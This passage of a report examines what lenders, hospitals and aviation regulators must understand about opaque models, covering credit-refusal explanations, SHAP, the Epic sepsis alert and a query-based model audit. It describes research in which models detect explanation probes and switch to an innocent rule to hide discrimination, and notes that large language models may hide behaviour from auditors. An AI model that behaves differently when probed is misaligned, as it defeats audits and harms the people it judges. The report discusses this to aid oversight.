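If the lender takes two years to find the flaw, the two models break even. A waiver is therefore reasonable in this example if the lender can show it would find such a flaw well before then. Better accuracy on last year's applications would not justify a waiver by itself.

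### Whether safeguards can replace understanding

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list safeguards that might come with a waiver, including frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, continuous monitoring, better control of data, human oversight, and "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme situations. For uses that could seriously affect customers or the bank, the firm might also have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a fault.

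Some of these safeguards work even if the lender does not know how the model reaches its decisions. If a lender caps the agent's total lending at $1 million a day, it limits the possible loss from bad loans, whatever caused the error. But the cap does not protect people the agent wrongly refuses, and most of the other safeguards require the lender to know something about the model.

Consistency tests are useful for a language model that might answer the same application differently on different days. They would not find the fault in the report's first lending example, because that model could give the same wrong answer every time. The lender would find that fault only if somebody first thought to check people who had recently changed jobs as a group.

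To set a circuit breaker's threshold, the lender must know what normal behaviour looks like and which conditions the model cannot handle. The breaker also needs a signal that arrives in time. Borrowers may take a year or more to default, which is too late for a breaker meant to stop the model within a month. The lender could watch the daily approval rate instead, which would catch a model that suddenly approved nearly everyone, but not one that accepted bad applicants in place of the same number of good ones.

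Human oversight has a related weakness, because a reviewer who sees only the word "refuse" cannot judge the model's reasons. The only real check is to decide the case again from the documents, which the lender could do for a random sample of applications. At 100,000 applications a year, a 2 per cent sample is 2,000, or about eight each working day. Reviewers who decided each case before seeing the model's answer would be less likely to simply agree with it. Sampling would show where the model and the staff disagree, but it would miss mistakes that both make.

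Stopping the model is practical only if the bank has something to use in its place. OSFI expects firms to plan for a model's failure and to keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback. The bank would also need staff who still knew how to run the fallback. A lender that had dismissed its loan officers after automating their work might be unable to switch the agent off without closing its lending business.

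These safeguards can reduce a lender's need to understand the model's internal mechanism, but the lender still needs to measure the model's performance and know the limits of its use. It needs this information to design the safeguards and to check whether they work. The Emirati rule is therefore partly right, although the word "fully" makes it too strict. A bank has no sound basis for a waiver if it knows neither how often its loan agent is wrong nor when to distrust it.

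Other safeguards mainly protect the bank. OSFI mentions setting aside capital to cover losses from a model's errors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing opaque models to calculate a bank's required capital only for certain kinds of risk, or applying a stricter "output floor", which limits how far a model can reduce that requirement. A floor would be a sensible answer to the problem at JPMorgan, where a manager planned to cut a capital measure by changing models. It would let banks benefit from better models without trusting them completely.

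A lender could apply every safeguard on the list well and still be unable to tell a refused applicant why they were refused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the guidelines they reviewed do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to customers affected by a model, and that different people need different explanations. A validator mainly wants to know how the model behaves across thousands of applications, while an applicant wants to know what decided their own.

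## Credit refusals: the reasons a lender must be able to give

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit has to tell them why. The duty dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. Legislators thought lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. They also wanted refused applicants to spot mistakes in their records and learn how to improve their chances.

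### What an American refusal letter must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

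The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a model marked an applicant down for the age of the car they wanted to buy, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what the car's age has to do with repaying a loan. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, although the bureau thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If an application passes the model and a loan officer then refuses it, the lender must give the officer's reasons.

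The duty is otherwise light. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Lenders may also choose among methods of selecting the reasons. One acceptable method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants.

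The two methods can disagree even about a simple points model. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 15 for credit history. Applicants who only just passed scored an average of 30 for income and 20 for credit history, so income is the bigger shortfall, at 10 points against 5. The averages for all applicants are 32 and 35, which makes credit history the bigger shortfall, at 20 points against 12. The lender could lawfully put either first.

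### Whether opacity is an excuse

In a May 2022 circular (Federal Register, 2022), the CFPB stated that lenders have the same duty to give reasons for refusing credit whatever technology they use. A lender may not use a complex model if that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence. The bureau added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check those approximations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

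The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave general reasons, mainly that it wanted to reduce compliance burdens and its own enforcement work. It said that much of its past guidance went beyond the law, but did not say that this circular had. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

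The circular's withdrawal did not excuse lenders with opaque models from giving reasons. The circular was never binding, and the bureau had based it on the Act and Regulation B, neither of which makes an exception for complicated models. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not affect the duty to give reasons. The most important of them removed liability for disparate impact.

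The CFPB now does less enforcement, but other federal regulators and the states can still act, and applicants can sue. Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest, which covered inaccurate refusal notices, two months after the bureau withdrew the circular. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 2027 Colorado will also require banks to show refused customers all the data an AI system used against them.

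### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, anyone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects, such as a credit refusal, can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court explained what that phrase means in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

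An Austrian phone company refused a contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the assessment. The firm claimed its method was a trade secret. It had already told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score. But *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, records that this score showed that she had very good credit, the opposite of the assessment behind the refusal.

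In 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm had broken the law. The Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had explained enough. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the firm should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also thought it should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The second court then asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

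The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, and CK could not do that without understanding the reasons. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, but the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the firm from explaining it. The court suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result could be enough. The firm also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the one it had described to her.

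Trade secrecy does not justify withholding an explanation either. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

A firm could produce the kind of explanation the court suggested by changing the customer's data and running the model again, without knowing how the model works inside. But the explanation has to be true of the decision in question. The "equal weighting" explanation was short and easy to understand, but it apparently had little to do with why CK could not get a phone contract.

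### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act classifies most models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Four of its articles are relevant to what a lender has to know.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Make the output clear enough for the deployer to interpret, and supply instructions that cover accuracy and limits |
| 14 | Developer, with measures for the deployer to carry out | Make effective human oversight possible, by people who know the model's limits, watch for automation bias and can override or stop it |
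| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the model, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people it is used in decisions about them |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the model's role in a decision that significantly harms someone, and the main elements of that decision |

Together, these articles require knowledge of a model's performance, the limits of its use and the reasons for individual outputs, but not of its internal mechanism. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a model's output, so a lender could not avoid it by having an officer sign each refusal.

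Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to credit models from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates to 24 July, postponed them. Articles 13, 14 and 26 now apply to such models from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so its original date may still hold. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those were also postponed. A refused borrower who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably first have to argue about whether it applied, a difficulty the GDPR right does not present.

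### Dividing a score among the factors

A lender with an opaque model needs a way to turn a score into reasons. SHAP, mentioned earlier, uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP divides an applicant's extra risk among the facts about the applicant in the same way.

Suppose a model predicts a 10 per cent chance of default when it is given neither the applicant's income nor their debts. It predicts 14 per cent with income alone, 20 per cent with debts alone, and 30 per cent with both. The method must divide the 20-point rise between the two factors. Each factor's effect depends on which is added first, so the method calculates the effects in both orders and averages them.

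| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 4 points (10 to 14) | 16 points (14 to 30) |
| Debt first | 10 points (20 to 30) | 10 points (10 to 20) |
| Average | 7 points | 13 points |

The lender would therefore name debt as the main reason. Income alone adds 4 points and debt alone adds 10. A further 6 points appear only when the two occur together, and the method gives half of those to each.

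A credit model usually needs a figure for every input, so to test the model without an applicant's income, the software substitutes figures from other people. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a proposal from the American bank Wells Fargo, uses a single reference profile that the bank would have approved. The number of calculations doubles with each factor. Six factors need 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant (*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, 2026), and thirty would need more than a billion, so lenders group related inputs or use shortcuts. Lenders can do all of this without examining the model's internal workings.

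### How such reasons go wrong

The two contributions add up exactly to the 20 points, which makes them look more certain than they are. They depend on whom the lender chose as the reference, and the method cannot test whether that choice was sensible. Grouping also loses detail. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that if a lender treats everything about credit cards as one factor, a bad result for that factor does not show whether the cause was heavy use of the cards, a high balance or a low limit.

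Nair and colleagues illustrated their method with a reference profile well inside the range the bank would accept. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for a reference close to the pass mark, because the letter should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. That seems right, and it matches one of the methods the CFPB accepts.

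Joint effects are harder to deal with. In the example above, an applicant who raised their income to the reference level would cut their predicted risk by 10 points, from 30 to 20 per cent, but the method attributes only 7 points to income. Shanklin and colleagues show how this can make a refusal letter misleading. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise a model's measure of risk by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter that gives two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries, and omits the combination that raised the risk most.

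Suppose the reference applicant's risk is zero on this scale and the lender accepts anyone below 6. The refused applicant's risk is 9.5. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, correcting it would lower their risk to 5.5 and get them the loan, but the letter gives them no reason to check it. If they corrected either of the two reasons in the letter, they would still be refused.

The obvious remedy, ranking each factor by what would happen if it alone changed, can also fail. Shanklin and colleagues describe a model that applies a penalty when either of two things is wrong. If both are wrong, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason.

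The same case shows why it is hard to test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model did. Suppose the letter names only the first of the two faults. One common test keeps that fault and replaces everything else with the reference figures. The penalty stays, so the reason passes. Another test removes the named fault and keeps everything else. The penalty stays again because of the second fault, so the reason fails. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A lender that reports that its explanations "passed a faithfulness test" therefore tells a regulator very little unless it also names the test and explains why it suits a refusal letter.

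Explanations can also vary from model to model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP's rankings of inputs across different models of default among credit card customers in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept similar places, but those in the middle often moved a lot. SHAP may still have described each model correctly, since two models can use the same data differently. But the third and fourth reasons in a refusal letter may well come from that middle group, and an applicant could receive different ones after the lender retrained its model.

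A lender could exploit this freedom by trying several references and groupings and keeping whichever produced the most innocent-looking letters. It could also build a model to deceive techniques such as SHAP and LIME, which run the model on artificial applications. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that could recognise these artificial cases. In a test on the records of 1,000 German borrowers, the model judged real applicants by sex alone but switched to a harmless rule for artificial ones. The deception worked better against LIME than against SHAP. A regulator who saw only the explanations could have missed the discrimination, but comparing the model's approval rates for men and women would have exposed it.

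### Models that need no separate explanation

A lender can avoid much of this trouble by choosing an additive model, in which each factor adds its own amount to the score regardless of the other factors. Nair and colleagues point out that finding reasons is straightforward for such models. Traditional points scorecards work this way. If income always added 4 and debt always added 10, their order would make no difference and there would be no joint effect to divide between them. The reasons would be the same amounts that produced the score, so nobody would have to check whether the explanation matched the model.

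The lender would still have to choose whom to compare the applicant with, as the points example showed. Even a simple model also has the problem of joint effects if it includes an interaction. A decision tree might refuse anyone who has both debts above 40 per cent of income and less than a year in their job. Neither condition is the reason by itself, but the lender can read the rule and put both in the letter. With an opaque model, the lender may not know that the two are connected.

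Having to explain refusals by letter is some reason to prefer a simpler model, even where an opaque one is more accurate. If a lender sent 20,000 refusals a year and its explanation method named a wrong principal reason 2 per cent of the time, 400 of those letters would be inaccurate. Each would be a possible breach of Regulation B, and few recipients would be able to tell. An opaque model has to improve on the simpler one by enough to justify that risk and the cost of checking the explanations.

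### True reasons for a bad decision

Bank supervisors mostly demand more when the consequences are more serious, and the Hand formula works the same way, but the duty to give reasons hardly varies. It is the same for a scorecard and a neural network, and CK had a right to an explanation when only €10 a month was at stake. An American lender may not use a model to refuse people if it cannot give accurate reasons for the refusals, however well the model predicts default.

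But a lender can satisfy the duty and still know little about its model. The lender in the report's first example, whose model overstates the risk of people who have recently changed jobs, could send each of them a letter giving "length of employment" as the reason. The letter would be specific, accurate and lawful. The lender could write it just by running the model with different inputs, without knowing how the network arrives at its scores or whether people who have just changed jobs default more often.

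The letters could still be useful as evidence, although Regulation B does not require the lender to count how often each reason appears. If the lender gave length of employment as a reason in 3,000 of 10,000 refusals in a year, a validator would have good reason to check that factor first.

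## Two hospital models: what testing found and what it missed

A hospital model's mistake can be harder to remedy than a refused loan, because the patient may die. Researchers compared one model's scores with a health system's own records and found that it performed poorly. By then, hundreds of hospitals had already adopted it. Another model was dangerous but would have passed that kind of test. Its builders discovered the danger only because a simpler program, using similar data, produced rules that people could read.

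### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals screen for it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hospitals can set it to alert staff when a score passes a chosen threshold.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records from the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers used clinical criteria and diagnostic codes to identify which patients had developed sepsis, then compared the results with the model's scores. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent.

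A standard summary of such a comparison is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

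With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total, but missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases (1,709). Only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. An alert is most useful when doctors have not yet acted, but the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reported Epic's reply that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed even more cases. It also would not have changed the AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

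Epic and the Michigan researchers also counted sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, and Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that hospitals and departments bill in different ways. Epic's figures may have been right by its own definition. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. But even a large test can't show whether the alerts will help a hospital's patients if it measures the wrong outcome.

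Results elsewhere varied widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments the model caught only 14.7 per cent of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Conditions can also change within one hospital. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*).

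### What a careful hospital would have done

A hospital could have found the problem before switching on the alerts by letting the model score patients silently for a few months and then checking which of them developed sepsis. This would not have required a large sample. If a hospital had 100 sepsis cases and the model missed 67, the true share of missed cases would probably lie between about 57 and 75 per cent, which is bad enough to act on. The burden of testing is small compared with the harm from missed sepsis, so under the Hand formula due care required the test.

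Running this test did not require seeing inside the model. The first version was a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results, so an engineer with the formula could have understood it, but Epic kept the details proprietary. Those details might have suggested one cause of the poor results, because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards adds little information. But only a comparison with patients' records could show how many cases the model missed.

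Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the model it replaced.

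The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. At those settings, 74 to 87 per cent of flagged patients did not have sepsis, depending on the site. The model's scores are also known to be unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases began within that hour and without a blood count.

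More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Epic. Some may have tested it and found it suited their patients. An organisation that had not done so would struggle to claim due care, because a leading medical journal had published the Michigan results four years earlier.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

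Another program in the project learned rules from the data. It was less accurate, but anyone could read its rules, and one was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger, but they concluded that the pattern was probably real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

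The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients. But they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, a network might have classed pregnancy as safe too. The project therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct the error by changing one weight.

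Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. Graphs show how each input changes the model's risk estimate, with a few more for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so being readable did not make it less accurate. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The rule-learning program had not revealed the chest pain pattern, so the project had been right to worry about flaws it had not found.

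Someone who reads a model may find patterns they cannot explain. In the graph for age, the risk of death jumped at about 86. The researchers could not tell whether the jump came from doctors treating older patients differently or was an accident of the data. An expert still had to decide which graphs to correct.

### Why good test scores hid the danger

Researchers usually test a model on patients whose records they held back from training. In the pneumonia project, those patients had been treated at the same hospitals as the training patients. Suppose the test records include 100 people with asthma, five of whom died despite intensive care. A model that gives each of them a 5 per cent risk matches the recorded death rate. If 20 of them would have died at home, the useful figure for deciding whom to admit is 20 per cent, but a model that gave that figure would score worse on the test.

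Reporting results separately for people with asthma would not expose the flaw either, and more records of the same kind would only confirm the wrong answer. The flaw is therefore harder to find than the one in the lending example, where a lender could compare predictions with repayments among people who had recently changed jobs.

The model correctly predicted who would die under the hospitals' usual care, but the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer could reasonably use the same predictions to set prices, because it wants to know what happens under usual care. The fault lay in using the model for admissions. Someone had to know what the model had learned and how doctors had treated the patients in the data to recognise that it was unsuitable for that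 use.

A deployer can sometimes find out what a model has learned without access to its internals. A sensitivity analysis that changed only the asthma entry would have revealed the pattern in the neural network. Testing each of the 46 inputs this way would be easy, but there are also 1,035 possible pairs. Someone with medical knowledge would then have to judge which results made sense.

### An audit through queries alone

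A language model can now do much of this work. In November 2026, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, reported a test on real patient records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries. They trained eight models on 25 facts about each patient. Four predicted death within six months, and four predicted either death or dependence on others. They then made three flawed copies of each model and planted one fault in each copy:

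- In eight copies, the model underestimated the risk for a particular group, such as women with one severe type of stroke. A patient in the group whose risk should have been 50 per cent got 27 per cent.
- In another eight, the effect of an established danger sign, such as drowsiness, ran the wrong way.
- In the last eight, the risk rose or fell abruptly at an arbitrary point, such as a certain blood pressure.

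GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times without knowing that anyone had planted flaws. It could only submit invented patients and receive predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts (96 per cent) on the 24 flawed models, and listed it first in all but one of the 69. All three misses were on the model with the smallest of the reversed danger signs. Because the three attempts on each flawed model always had the same outcome, the effective sample size is 24, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 80 to 99 per cent.

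Liu and Yang wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24, but they knew which kinds to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model's instructions also named the three kinds of problem, but it had to supply the medical knowledge itself. We can learn little from either result about kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of.

The audits also produced many false or trivial reports. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, often a tiny step in a model built from decision trees. But 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. On the sound models, the auditor listed an average of 17 problems. A hospital would need a way to sort such a list, and Liu and Yang suggest that a program check each report against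 the model before a person reads it.

The study does not show whether access to the weights would have helped find the flaws. Liu and Yang supplied weights for only two models, both sound neural networks, and the auditor described them about equally well with and without the weights. The best evidence that an auditor doesn't need the weights is still Liu and Yang's earlier study, in which they planted a bias in only one small network.

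A query audit might well have caught the asthma pattern, since it resembles a reversed danger sign, and the auditor found seven of the eight planted reversals. But unlike the planted flaws, which contradicted the patient records, the asthma pattern agreed with them. Liu and Yang also checked 601 unexpected relationships that the auditor had found in the sound models, and only 11 per cent held in patients who joined the trial later. Checking against later patients is a good way to find patterns that are just noise, but the asthma pattern would probably have passed, because later patients with asthma would have received intensive care too.

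Each audit took a median of 16 minutes, so a hospital would spend more time sorting the reports than running the audit. That time is easy to justify for a model with a few dozen inputs and serious consequences. The results do not carry over to large language models, which accept far more varied inputs and may hide behaviour from an auditor.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should not require more explanation for AI than for other treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories about how treatments work have often turned out to be wrong. London thought hospitals should rely on careful evidence of a model's accuracy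 and reliability, and that insisting on an explanation could lead to deaths if it meant using a less accurate model.

The sepsis alert supports London's argument. The second version was harder to interpret but worked better, and explaining the first version would not have made it a good model.

The pneumonia case shows a limit of the comparison with drugs. In a randomised drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then compare the results, so they can learn what the drug does even if they cannot explain how it works. Most tests of medical models compare predictions with past records, without changing anyone's care. Such a test can show that the predictions were accurate, but not that patients would be better off if doctors acted on them.

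Evidence about the sepsis alerts has the same gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether the new version reduced deaths. Epic pointed to a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4 per cent fall in deaths from sepsis, but other improvements in care could also explain the fall. A hospital could learn more by choosing at random which patients' alerts reach the staff. Researchers have already run a randomised trial in an emergency department to see whether a sepsis warning system led to quicker antibiotics.

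A trial would fairly answer the demand for an explanation, but someone must first decide that it is safe to run. The pneumonia researchers were planning a trial and refused to include the neural networks because patients might have died before the results revealed the problem. Drug companies test a new drug in the laboratory and on animals before giving it to people, and examining what a model has learned can serve a similar purpose.

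Even a successful trial can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a pneumonia model guides the care of 20,000 patients, while another 20,000 receive usual care. In the first group, 1,000 have asthma, and sending them home causes 100 extra deaths. If better decisions prevent 300 deaths among the other 19,000, the trial still shows 200 fewer deaths with the model. Someone who thought to check the results for patients with asthma separately would find the flaw in this trial, but not in a test on past records.

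A hospital can therefore reasonably use a model that nobody can explain if a good trial has tested the same use on similar patients. Without such a trial, accuracy on past records is enough only if doctors' earlier decisions could not have distorted the outcomes in those records. Otherwise, the hospital also needs to examine what the model has learned.

### The FDA's draft framework

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a way to match the evidence for a model to what depends on it. The guidance covers AI that companies use to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It would not apply to a hospital's sepsis alert, but a hospital could borrow the method.

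A company first states the question it wants to answer and the exact role the model will play. It then rates the model's risk by combining two factors. *Model influence* is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious a wrong answer would be, whether or not it came from a model. Under the FDA's approach, unlike the American bank guidance, a model's complexity does not raise its rating.

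In the FDA's high-risk example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would be sent home. The model would be the only basis for that decision, so its influence is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a participant could have the reaction far from help.

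The FDA's other example is a model that checks photographs of vials to see whether they contain the right amount of Drug B. A wrong amount could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure a sample from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and its overall risk medium. The FDA gives no example of a low-risk model. One might be a model that looks for harmless differences in tablet colour, if staff also inspect a sample.

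The FDA may ask for full details of a high-risk model's design, training data and testing, and it expects the model to meet stricter performance standards. It may ask for very little about some low-risk models. A company would have to describe a neural network's structure and parameters, but the draft does not require it to explain what each part does.

The guidance was not final as of 20 October 2026. *The FDA* (Davies, 2026) described it as a draft in February, and FDA's *Newly added guidance documents* does not include it among the drug guidance listed since January. The agency has lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer. The acting commissioner says AI remains a priority, but *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures have left the pace of the agency's AI work uncertain.

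Under the FDA's method, a pneumonia model that decided alone whom to send home would be high-risk, like the model for Drug A. The sepsis alert would have less influence, since a doctor or nurse decides what to do about each alert. Their involvement lowers the model's risk rating only if staff would also notice sepsis without an alert. If they came to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient was safe, the model would have more influence than the hospital had assumed.

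A high rating brings closer scrutiny, but the company must still look for the right fault. Earlier participants who took Drug A were all observed in hospital. If the company trained its model to predict which of them came to serious harm, the most vulnerable people could have looked safe because they were treated promptly, as happened with pneumonia patients who had asthma. The company should instead train the model to predict the reaction itself, whether or not doctors treated it in time.

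## Aircraft software: when testing cannot supply enough evidence

If an airliner's flight controls fail, everyone on board may die, so regulators want such failures to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test a system for that long, so aviation needs other grounds for trusting software. Most of these depend on engineers being able to read the program, and nobody can read a neural network in the same way.

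### Evidence graded by the worst outcome

Developers of airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. That effect determines the software's level, from A to E, and the level determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
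|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: a few people killed or seriously hurt | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | 2 | No set amount of the code |
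| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, but someone other than the author of the work must check 30 objectives instead of five. Level A also requires more structural coverage, meaning that the tests must exercise the code more thoroughly. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its wheels are up. At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At Level B, they must also include one test that sets off the warning and one that doesn't. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes three tests: low with the wheels up, high with the wheels up, and low with the wheels down.

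From Level C upwards, the developer must also trace every requirement to the code and every piece of code to a requirement. If the tests cover all the requirements but never run some of the code, either a requirement is missing or that code should not be there.

These checks reveal almost nothing about a neural network. The program that runs one is short, because it repeats the same multiplications and additions, and a single input may execute every statement in it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no engineer can trace a weight back to a requirement.

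### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a program fails on any one trial with probability p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean run would be surprising, so a tester who sees one can rule out such a high p with 95 per cent confidence. The highest failure rate that the tester cannot rule out is the one at which

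(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that a program fails no more than once in 10,000 trials. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years.

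A bank could meet the smaller target. The loan agent described earlier handles 2,000 applications a day, so it would process 30,000 in 15 days. People would have to check the answers, which at 15 minutes each would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of one person's time. If the agent made no mistakes, the bank could be reasonably confident that it would make no more than about one mistake every five days on similar applications.

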